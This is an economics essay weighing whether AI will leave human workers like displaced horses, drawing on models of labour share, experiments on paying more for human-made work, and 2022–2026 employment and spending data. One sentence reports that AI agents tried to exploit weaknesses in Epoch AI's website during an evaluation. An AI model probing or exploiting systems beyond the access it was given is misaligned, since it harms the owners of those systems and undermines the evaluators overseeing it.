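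If AI needs a person for some part of every job, plentiful computing has the opposite effect, and all the income goes to workers. Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some tests. Yet demand for their work and their pay have reached record highs, because scans vary in practice and somebody has to take responsibility for the result.

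Tractors worked in much the same way for farmers. They replaced horses but still needed a driver, so they left work for people.

Garicano then lets entrepreneurs turn messy needs into new tasks that AI can do, at a cost C. This cost includes describing the task, finding the data, checking the result and settling who is liable. If C is less than z, the value AI creates on a task, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until they have used up the spare computing, and a unit of AI rents for z − C. If C is at least z, they create no new tasks, and AI fills the limited number of existing ones.

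Suppose AI solves 80% of problems, each worth $1, and a new problem costs 30 cents to define. An AI working alone nets 50 cents per problem. A person who can solve 60% alone and asks AI about the rest nets 46 cents, if helping takes the AI a fifth as long as working on a problem alone. If defining a problem costs 79 cents, the AI nets 1 cent and the person slightly less, and at 80 cents neither earns anything.

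Garicano concludes that people will become like horses only if three things are true at once: AI can work without people, there is more computing power than problems to use it on, and new problems cost too much to define. This usefully corrects the idea that cheap AI is enough by itself. But his conditions describe when some people's work becomes worthless, while the worker argument requires only that wages fall below the cost of living. In Garicano's model, wages are still positive at a definition cost of 79 cents, but they might not be enough to live on.

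The model also assumes that the thousandth new problem is worth as much as the first and is no harder to define. Garicano thinks there is a vast supply of hard problems in education, medicine and science, which is plausible. But if the most valuable problems ran out first, the rent for AI would fall, and wages would fall with it.

### Which assumptions current AI strains

Computing power is not yet plentiful in Garicano's sense. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. For now, this looks most like the regime in which people are worth paying because their work saves computing power.

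The assumption that AI needs a person has become harder to defend. AI agents, which carry out many steps without further instructions, can do some jobs that used to take an engineer an hour. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging by a software engineer cost $50 to $100, and that the same task would cost $1 to $10 if OpenAI's GPT-5 could do it. But employers still have reason to keep a person in charge. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. It has also reported that AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in its website during an outside evaluation.

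Simple examples of comparative advantage usually assume a fixed number of workers, which fits AI badly. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents on the most advanced models at once. If each agent worked around the clock at a person's pace, together they would add roughly 4 to 20% to the hours worked by the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. With the exponents used above, a 20% increase in labour, with no other change, would lower wages by about 7%.

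That is far from a collapse, but it is an average. Most of these agents would compete for work done on computers, where the effect would be much larger, and would barely affect a plumber's work. The same chips could also run billions of agents using efficient open models, though those models are less capable.

DeLong returned to the question in March 2026 in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, after the journalist Annie Lowrey asked in *The Atlantic* whether workers were coal or horses. More efficient steam engines made coal more useful, so people burned more of it, while horses had to compete with the engines. DeLong thinks programmers are like coal so far, since cheaper software has increased demand for both software and people who can produce it. But he thinks any kind of work, including knowledge work, can become horse-like over longer periods.

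Wages might give little warning before they fall. While a job still needs a person for one step, AI can make that person more productive and better paid, as seems to have happened with radiologists. Once AI can do that step too, no one can charge more for the job than the AI costs. Horse numbers gave little warning either. American farms were still adding horses and mules in the mid-1910s, when cars and trucks were already on the roads.

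## Whether buyers will keep paying for human work

People could still charge more than the cost of AI if some buyers want a person to do the work. Albrecht doubts that people will ever run out of things to buy from one another. In a May 2026 essay, he traces where people next spend each dollar that automation saves, drawing on a working paper he describes as mostly basic accounting.

In his accounting, three things determine what workers earn: how much people spend in total, which activities they spend it on, and how much human labour each activity contains. As a formula:

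workers' income = E × (s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + …)

E is total spending, each s is the share of spending that goes to one activity, and each h is the share of that activity's price that becomes someone's pay, anywhere in the supply chain. Under Albrecht's strict definition, people become horses only if h falls to zero for everything anyone buys.

Suppose a household pays an accountant $500 a year, of which $300 becomes wages. AI then does the accounts for $50 with no human labour, leaving the household $450 to spend on something else. If it buys restaurant meals and 60% of the bill becomes wages, other workers gain $270. If it buys streaming subscriptions and only 5% becomes wages, they gain about $22. To make up for the lost $300, two-thirds of the new spending would have to go to wages. Tabarrok points out that horses couldn't recover in this way, because people spent the income that engines created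 mostly on things horses couldn't provide.

### A floor of 4.5%

Albrecht tests his argument on an extreme case in which AI automates 85% of the economy, including accounting, law, logistics and most management and media. The other 15% of spending goes to services such as elder care, in-person teaching, surgery, live performance, skilled trades and therapy, and human labour makes up at least 30% of their cost. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%.

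He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as reliable as the two numbers he assumed. If 5% of spending went to things with 10% human labour in them, the bound would be 0.5%.

A positive labour share also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it depends on how much the economy grows. The table assumes output per worker starts at $100,000 and the labour share at 60%.

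| Output per worker | Average pay at a 60% share | Average pay at a 4.5% share |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $4,500 |
| $500,000 | $300,000 | $22,500 |
| $1.33 million | $800,000 | $60,000 |
| $5 million | $3 million | $225,000 |

Without growth, average pay would fall to $4,500 a year, which is below upkeep in any rich country. Output per worker would have to grow 13-fold to bring pay back to $60,000, which would take about 130 years at 2% annual growth or 27 years at 10%. After that, workers would earn more than they do now, even though almost all income would go to others. Albrecht is right that a falling labour share is different from falling demand for labour, but whether the two occur together depends on growth, which his bound doesn't include.

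These figures are averages over everyone who wants to work. If only 15% of workers found jobs in the surviving activities, they could earn $30,000 each with no growth, while the other 85% earned nothing. In practice, many of the others would apply for the same jobs and push pay down.

### Where the savings went before

Albrecht's main evidence is the shift of American spending from goods to services. In 1929 most consumer spending went to physical goods, and today about two-thirds goes to services. Factories made goods much cheaper, and people spent much of the money they saved on healthcare, education and restaurants instead of more goods. Service industries pay employees a larger share of their value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) than goods producers do.

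The same thing can happen within a single industry for a while. Albrecht cites the economist James Bessen on early textile mills. Power looms cut the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and the mills employed more workers for decades. Eventually people had enough cloth, and further automation reduced employment.

The reason the money went to services is less clear. When goods become cheap, people may spend differently because they are richer, which economists call an income effect, or because relative prices have changed. Imas's *What will be scarce?* cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) that income effects account for over 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services. This supports Albrecht's argument, because if people had mostly been responding to lower prices, they would spend the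 money that AI saves on cheap AI products.

But this history comes from a time when no machine could nurse a patient or teach a class. People who spent more on nursing may have wanted a human nurse or only the care. The statistics also count rent as a service, and very little rent becomes wages.

Albrecht also compares industries. In those that buy the most software relative to their value added, 67% of value added goes to labour, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. He takes this as a sign that heavy use of digital tools hasn't driven people out. This is weak evidence, though. Banks and consultancies buy a lot of software because they employ a lot of people at desks, while the industries that buy the least probably include farming and mining, where much of the income goes to the owners of land and minerals. Also, until recently almost all software needed a person to use it, so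 the pattern may not hold for software that doesn't.

### What people pay for a human maker

Albrecht himself writes that nobody wants labour for its own sake, and that a restaurant wants orders taken, customers reassured and mistakes corrected. A machine that did all this well would meet the restaurant's needs, so his floor is much safer if some buyers want the person as well as the service.

Imas believes buyers will keep paying for human work in what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, care, therapy, hospitality and art. By his count, these activities employ nearly 50 million Americans. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. In *Someday we will all be artists*, he compares AI to photography, which pushed painting towards Impressionism and the movements that followed,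 but took away many portrait painters' livelihoods.

Experiments mostly confirm that people think less of a work when they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers showed people the same work and changed only the label. Paintings labelled as AI-made got lower ratings for beauty and worth, and labels had comparable effects on music and news headlines. Some people marked down the AI-labelled works even though they said they couldn't tell the difference. In research covered by ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), listeners preferred AI music until they learned where it came from. This kind of premium for human work lasts only as long as buyers can find out whether a person or a machine made a work.

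A preference for human work also has to show up in what people pay. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they did not have to spend any money. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson asked 654 people to judge a short story labelled as either human or AI work, then say how much money or work they would give to finish reading it, with real stakes. People rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they offered just as much to finish it and spent as long reading it.

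The evidence from an actual market is worse for human makers. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online marketplace with over 3.2 million images from 62,000 artists and producers. Buyers readily chose AI images, and the number of human-made images for sale fell sharply, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Many of these buyers were writers who needed a picture for a blog post or businesses that needed one for a pamphlet. For them the picture is an intermediate input, and few pamphlet readers ask who drew the illustrations. Since firms buy much human work this way, consumers' preference for human makers may protect only the last step before the final sale.

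### The exclusivity experiments

Another reason Imas expects a lasting premium is that people want what others can't have. The desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with other people. Imas and Madarász tested for this desire in four experiments with real purchases, reported in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023).

| Participants | Item for sale | What changed | Result |
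|---|---|---|---|
| 118, in a laboratory | A custom T-shirt | Random exclusion of some buyers | Median offer of $5 instead of $2.50, mean up nearly 50% |
| 274, in a laboratory | A custom T-shirt, by auction | Random exclusion of some bidders | Average bid 78 cents higher |
| 446, online | A print of a painting by one of the authors | Three other people at risk of exclusion instead of one | Offers up 68 cents from $3.67 if the others wanted the print at least as much, no clear change if they wanted it less |
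| 100, online | The same print | Only 60 of the 100 able to buy | Median offer of $6 instead of $4 |

The effect looks real, and the third experiment supports it, because exclusion raised offers only when the excluded people might have wanted the print more. But Imas and Albrecht both overstate its size when they write that willingness to pay roughly doubled, which is true only of the median in the first experiment. Imas says the median nearly doubled in the fourth experiment too, but it rose by half. All the purchases were small, and people paid out of $10 or $15 the researchers had given them.

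Imas and Graelin Mandel later compared human work with AI work, which none of these four experiments had done. They asked people to bid for physical art prints, and varied how much AI had supposedly contributed and how many copies there were. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated print by 21%. Imas thinks people feel that anyone could make another copy of AI work, however few exist. His account doesn't give the number of participants or the size of their bids.

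These percentages are the premium for being the only copy, not the premium for human work. If a human-made print and an AI print were each worth $10 in a large edition, the human-made print would be worth $14.40 as the only copy and the AI print $12.10, so the human-made print would be worth 19% more.

Exclusivity doesn't necessarily create work either. The T-shirts and prints in the first four experiments became more valuable because fewer people could buy them, although they took no more work to make. A seller who prints 60 copies instead of 100 may earn more while needing less labour. Exclusivity supports many jobs only if people want exclusive use of somebody's time, such as a private tutor's. Imas extends his argument to teachers, nurses and therapists, but the experiments tested only shirts and prints.

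### Trammell's answer

Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, starts by making the case for human work in its simplest mathematical form:

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Here u is a person's well-being, K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can raise u by at most 10, and human services by at most 1. People in this example could live well without one another's work, but if K keeps growing and L doesn't, they end up spending nearly all their money on human services.

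The price of machine-made goods follows the value of one more unit, which falls as the goods become more plentiful. Someone with a warehouse full of luxury goods would rather have one concert ticket than a second full warehouse. Eventually, each doubling of machine-made goods cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, so total spending on them falls.

Trammell thinks this is probably wrong in practice, mainly because AI will invent new kinds of goods as well as make more of the old ones. The table applies his formula with L fixed at 1. In the last column, the number of kinds of machine-made goods grows as fast as their total quantity, and each kind can add up to 10.

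| Machine-made goods per person | Labour share, same kinds of goods | Labour share, new kinds keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 8 | 93% | 1% |

His best-known example is Coca-Cola. Original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as companies kept inventing other drinks. If the only other soft drink had been 7Up, people would have tired of 7Up as production grew, and Coke would have taken a rising share of spending. Similarly, people in Mongolia still spend almost none of their money on singers, because there are now cars and phones to buy. An economist there in the year 1000, unaware that such goods would exist, might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers.

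Trammell also argues that human services could lose buyers even if they were free, because they take up the customer's time. A concert takes an evening, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more by spending the evening there. He compares this to offering free rides on slow, bumpy horses, which few people would take once the novelty wore off. The argument works best for entertainment. Nurses and cleaners don't compete for the customer's evening in the same way, though robots might eventually do their work too.

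Human services also compete with other scarce things, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and minerals. In the United States, mining makes up 1.2% of GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% and pay less than 0.6% of GDP in wages. Some machine-made goods may also keep their value however plentiful they become, because buyers want more of them than their rivals have, as armies do with drones and companies do with advertising.

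Finally, machines that build machines keep getting cheaper, so owners may put a growing share of their income into investment that involves no human labour. Albrecht's 15% is a share of all final spending, including investment. If investment rose to 80% of spending, households would have to spend three-quarters of the remaining 20% on his human-intensive activities to keep the share at 15%.

Albrecht replies that new products would have to draw money away from every human-intensive activity at once. That is true if the labour share has to reach zero. But Trammell writes that a share that stayed below 5% would have much the same consequences for inequality and influence, so Albrecht's floor of 4.5% does little to weaken his argument. They disagree less about wages. Trammell's argument is about the labour share, and he thinks wages would rise in the most straightforward models, though he doesn't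 rule out that they could fall to zero.

### What would settle the disagreement

Imas points out that rich households already spend a larger share of their money on in-person dining, entertainment and education, and he expects others to do the same as AI makes them richer. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that rich people in every period have spent more on human services, yet performers' share of spending has stayed near zero while everyone became far richer. Studying the medieval rich wouldn't have shown how an ordinary American spends money today. Imas thinks performers are too narrow an example, since the relational sector also includes care and teaching.

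A study by Joachim Hubmer, which Imas and Trammell both cite, supports part of each argument. He found that richer American households buy more labour-intensive goods and services, which should have raised labour's share of income as the country grew richer. That share fell anyway, because new technology created more uses for capital. If household records over the next decade show the whole population spending a growing share of its budget on human services while AI products multiply, that would support Imas's argument. If the rich still spend more on such services than the poor but everyone's share falls, Trammell is probably right.

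We can't tell which of the two views is right from total spending on nurses or waiters while machines can do only part of those jobs. Cases where a cheap machine already does the whole job, and buyers know it, are more informative. In chess, people spend more to watch humans play than to watch programs, as Trammell acknowledges. Buyers of stock images, however, moved to AI. Driverless taxis could soon provide a larger test in cities where passengers can also choose a human driver. The test would be how much extra passengers regularly pay for the driver, with their own money and after the novelty of driverless cars has worn off. Trammell says many people already prefer the driverless car.

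Buyers' response to work done partly with AI also needs testing, because many people who sell a human touch will use AI for the rest of the job. In the experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued AI-labelled art less even when the AI had only helped a human artist. If customers feel the same about a therapist who uses AI to prepare, such workers may have to choose between charging a premium for human work and using AI to get more done.

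### The work left for horses

Horses have never met Albrecht's definition of "becoming horses," because people who bet on a race or pay for a riding lesson are still buying something that includes a horse's work. Even the best machine can't compete with horses in these activities, because a race between motorcycles isn't a horse race.

This protection supports a fairly small number of animals. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, nearly all kept for recreation, which was about a fifth of the number in 1910. The human population tripled over that period, so the country went from about one animal for every three people to one for every fifty. Americans still wanted horses for their own sake and had far more money to spend on them, but they also had cars, films and television. This looks more like Trammell's soft drinks than Imas's relational sector.

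Even a fifth overstates how much paid work is left for horses, because many riding horses earn nothing and their owners keep them for pleasure. Trammell lists racehorses, along with sports teams and famous hotels, as things people buy partly for status, accepting a lower financial return.

Being human might matter in a much wider range of work than being a horse does, including teaching children and sitting with a dying parent. People also keep what they earn, while a racehorse's winnings go to its owner. But if human work shrank in the same proportion as the number of horses, four in five workers would have no work, and they would still be alive and need an income.

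The surviving work also went to different animals. A plough horse in 1925 couldn't be used for racing, and breeders produced other horses for that. Trammell raises a similar possibility for people, in which the labour share holds up only because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums, while everyone else's pay keeps shrinking relative to the economy.

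## What employment and spending data show so far

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, applies the horse comparison to his own job in *Horses*, an essay he gave as a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025 and posted that December. He writes that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, with no noticeable effect on horses for the first 120 years. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

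In 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at a thousandth of what he cost. He hopes people will have two decades, as horses did, but expects them to have much less time.

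The displacement of horses took about four decades. In 1950, American farms still had about 8 million horses and mules, just under 60% fewer than in 1930 and about 70% below the 1918 peak. A 90% fall between 1930 and 1950 would have left fewer than 2 million.

The timeline in Jones's chess example is also a little too fast. He writes that computers gained 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and that grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against computers in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later. A 90% score means a lead of about 380 points, so the reversal would take about 15 years at that rate.

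His main point still holds after these corrections, because steady progress can end in a sudden loss of work. How sudden depends on how much the jobs differ. If a machine must become ten times cheaper to take over the last job than to take over the first, and it improves 20% a decade, that takes about 126 years. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as in the estimate for AI that Epoch AI lists, it takes 11 months. Cost isn't the only obstacle, though, since a cheaper Fordson tractor still couldn't weed between rows.

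### What one workplace can show

Jones's experience resembles what happened to the horse-drawn coaches between Liverpool and Manchester. Nearly all of them disappeared within three years, while the number of horses in Britain kept growing. One kind of work can disappear quickly in one place without much effect on total employment.

Answering questions was also only part of Jones's job. AI can automate a task without automating the whole job, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes a book by Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu on this distinction. Jones doesn't say what he did with the time he saved. A company that makes an AI model will also probably use it sooner than most other companies.

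Jones's figures show that more demand need not help workers. Claude answered more than seven times as many questions as he and his colleagues ever had. Cheap answers greatly increased the number of questions, much as canals increased freight, but nearly all the extra questions went to Claude.

Jason Furman (2026), who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, gives a second example in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did then. He estimates that AI could do 95% of his work as a junior staffer there in the 1990s, but not the chair's work, which is mostly meetings, speeches and testimony. He also thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office that hires similar people, are safer because they spend more time running meetings and building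 coalitions. If AI could affect two such similar offices so differently, one AI company is a poor guide to the whole labour market.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some of the most detailed evidence on other workplaces comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work is susceptible to AI, then track employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

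Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

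This doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. Some who would once have gone into exposed jobs probably took other jobs instead, which widens the gap by both lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%.

The firms shrank these jobs mainly by hiring fewer people. Young workers didn't leave or lose exposed jobs more often than before. The decline was largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them, and there was no similar decline where they mostly use it as a helper. Base pay barely changed, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

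### The dispute over interest rates

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI were already falling in 2022, according to a review from Brookings, a Washington think tank. They think rising interest rates explain the timing better than AI does. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and did the same for other possible causes. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth.

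| Adjusted for | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. This isn't conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices. The timing is more persuasive, because the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

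Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference, halving the shortfall. After all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. But something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much smaller in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey (2 points, and possibly zero) than in the ADP data (13 points). ADP's clients include too many large firms to represent the whole country.

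In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used another government survey to check whether unemployment among new graduates jumped in the summer of 2026. They found no jump, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is reassuring about unemployment, though a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

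*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found almost the opposite of the payroll pattern. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in those that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Low-paid service workers lost the most. They are not an obvious first target for AI, so something other than AI may explain part of the result.

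Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of some young office workers. The 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, and nobody has yet separated AI's share of it from the effects of other changes after 2022.

### Goldman Sachs on the horse question

In January 2026 Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours and raise labour productivity by 15%. They expect it to displace 6 to 7% of workers but to raise unemployment by only about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or 1 million people, based on what happened after earlier productivity gains. *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (Edwards, 2026) presents their work as an answer to Leontief's question.

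The second number is much smaller than the first because they expect displaced workers to find other jobs. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so 6 to 7% is about 10 or 11 million. If AI displaced those workers evenly over ten years and each took a year to find new work, about a million would be unemployed at any time. If none found new work, the unemployment rate would rise by 6 or 7 percentage points.

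Goldman's estimate therefore assumes that new work will appear, which the worker argument disputes. Briggs and Dong have historical evidence for this assumption. Only 40% of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago, and more than 6 million work in computer occupations that are 30 to 40 years old. But this evidence comes from machines that left people plenty to do, and a machine that can do a quarter of the work is still more like the Fordson than the later tractors that replaced horses.

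### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a group that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued.

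About 700,000 of the missing jobs existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The other 800,000 are a less certain loss, because they would exist only if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, so a general slump can't explain the shortfall.

The researchers attribute the missing workers to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which fits the payroll study. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The researchers also name high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Firms that hired too many people in 2021 would have needed fewer new workers in 2023 even without AI.

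### Is spending separating from wages?

If people were starting to become unnecessary as consumers, wages would make up less of national income while total spending held up. The US labour share has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. It was mostly above 60% until the early 2000s, but most of the fall came before ChatGPT was released.

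Spending also seems to depend more on the rich than it used to. Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimated in 2025 that the highest-earning tenth of households did about half of all consumer spending, up from just over a third in the 1990s. But in the government's survey of household spending, even the top fifth accounted for only about two-fifths of the total in 2023. Surveys tend to miss some of what rich people buy, so the actual concentration may be somewhere between the two estimates.

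Neither estimate shows that consumption can be sustained without wages, because many households in the top tenth live on large salaries. Some of them are lawyers, programmers and managers whose work AI might do. If they lost those salaries, some of the economy's biggest spenders would spend less. A better test would sort consumer spending by whether the money came from wages, property or the government.

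AI investment is a clearer case of demand that doesn't come from households. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that the extra investment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

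Imports account for most of the difference. About a percentage point of the extra spending went to foreign equipment, which adds to output in the countries that made it. The consumer argument is about total output, so the American figure understates how much demand AI investment creates worldwide.

The stock market boom added about the same amount, for a total of 0.6% of GDP. Shareholders who feel richer can spend more without earning a higher wage, so this is probably the best current example of spending rising independently of wages. The effect is still small and could reverse. In Furman's simulation, an end to both booms would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second, far short of a recession.

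His estimates also apply to an economy close to full employment. When AI companies buy more there, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates and other firms invest less. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has already fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP. If millions of people had lost their wages, workers and factories would be idle, and the same investment could add much more to output. So investment could still replace consumer spending later, even if its effect is small now.

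However, replacing household consumption would take an enormous amount of investment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the American build-out will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the canal, railway or highway booms. Household consumption is about 68% of GDP, so the build-out would replace only about a twentieth of it, even if every dollar stayed in the country. He expects the five largest builders to invest over $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in for the first time, so they increasingly depend on lenders and outside investors.

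### Why calm totals prove little

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had small and mixed effects on jobs so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI, and that most of the AI transition is probably still to come.

Horse numbers rose until shortly before their long fall, so we would expect stable employment and spending totals early on whether or not people face the same outcome. Suppose someone gives the horse outcome a 20% chance and thinks stable figures at this stage are 80% likely if it is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. Seeing stable figures should then lower their estimate only to about 17%. Stable figures would be much stronger evidence against it if they lasted after AI could do most jobs and most firms had tried to use it. In the Census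 Bureau data that Brookings cites, fewer than a fifth of firms used AI.

Totals can also hide a large change in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if the whole 19% shortfall in those jobs were lost work, total employment would be about 1% lower, a drop that an ordinary change in the economy could easily hide.

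For horses, prices, breeding and purchases of new farm power changed well before the total did. The table gives the closest measures for people.

| Early sign for horses | Closest measure for people | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Horse prices halved | Starting pay in exposed jobs | No clear link with exposure among young workers, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| Farmers bred fewer colts | Hiring of young workers | Down in exposed jobs |
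| Most new farm power came from tractors | Share of additional work that firms give to AI | Only scattered cases, such as Jones's questions |
| Horse prices fell where there were few tractors | Pay in jobs AI can't do | Hard to separate from other causes |

Hiring has shown the clearest change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now tracks employment every month by age and exposure to AI, so anyone can see whether the gap spreads to older workers. If it spread to people in their thirties, that would be more worrying than a wider gap among 22-year-olds, because it would suggest that experience no longer protects people.

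Starting pay is probably the next thing to watch. Employers can stop hiring quickly but are slow to cut wages, so steady pay doesn't yet mean that demand for these workers is steady. Layoff announcements are less useful because, as Brookings points out, chief executives would rather blame AI than admit they hired too many people after the pandemic.

If young people who can't get office work apply for jobs in shops and care homes, pay could fall there too (last row of the table), as southern horses lost value when the North sold its surplus. Studies that compare exposed jobs with unexposed ones would miss this, because workers in both groups would be worse off.

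The consumer argument would be tested if output kept growing for several years while total pay fell, with investment or property owners' spending making up the difference. A falling labour share alone isn't enough, since total pay can still rise. The United States was still close to full employment in late 2026, so its data can't yet show whether its economy can grow without most people's wages.

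## Property, votes and political power, which horses never had

People who lose their wages for good need some other claim on what the economy produces. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that horses, as far as we can tell, accepted their economic irrelevance without protest. They gave four reasons why people might avoid the same fate: people want contact with other people, and they can own capital, vote and revolt.

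The wish for human contact keeps people in work only as long as buyers will pay for it, and the evidence on whether they will is mixed. Property, votes and revolt could protect people even if nobody wanted their work.

### What an equal share of capital would pay

Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people own all the private wealth in capitalist societies, either directly or through institutions such as retirement funds. If machines earned all the income, it would still go to people, but most people own very little. The poorer half of American households held 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). This excludes shares held through workplace pension plans, so the true figure is somewhat higher. The richest 1% owned 31.7% of all household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about as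 much as the bottom 90% combined. CBS News reports that this was their largest share since records began in 1989.

Income from capital is just as concentrated. The U.S. Treasury's *Distribution of Income by Source* (2024) projected that families would receive $4.5 trillion from capital in 2025, before tax, and $16.4 trillion from labour. The highest-income tenth of families would get 78% of the capital income, and the bottom half 2.5%.

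Today's capital income of $4.5 trillion, shared equally among about 342 million people, would give each person $13,200 a year. That is less than the 2025 federal poverty guideline of $15,650 for someone living alone. A family of four would get $52,900, well above its guideline of $32,150. But labour income averages $47,900 a person, so capital income could not replace wages even if everybody owned the same amount of capital.

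Suppose machines did all the work and total income stayed the same. The owners of capital would then receive what workers used to earn. The table shows yearly income per person before tax and benefits, assuming each tenth of families contains the same number of people. The last column divides all income the way capital income is divided today.

| | Capital income now | Labour income now | All income paid to today's owners |
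|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $700 | $13,800 | $3,100 |
| Next 40% | $6,300 | $53,400 | $29,200 |
| Top tenth | $103,600 | $183,000 | $478,500 |
| Everyone | $13,200 | $47,900 | $61,100 |

With equal ownership, everyone would get $61,100. With today's ownership, the bottom half would lose almost four-fifths of its income from work and capital, and the next 40% would lose about half.

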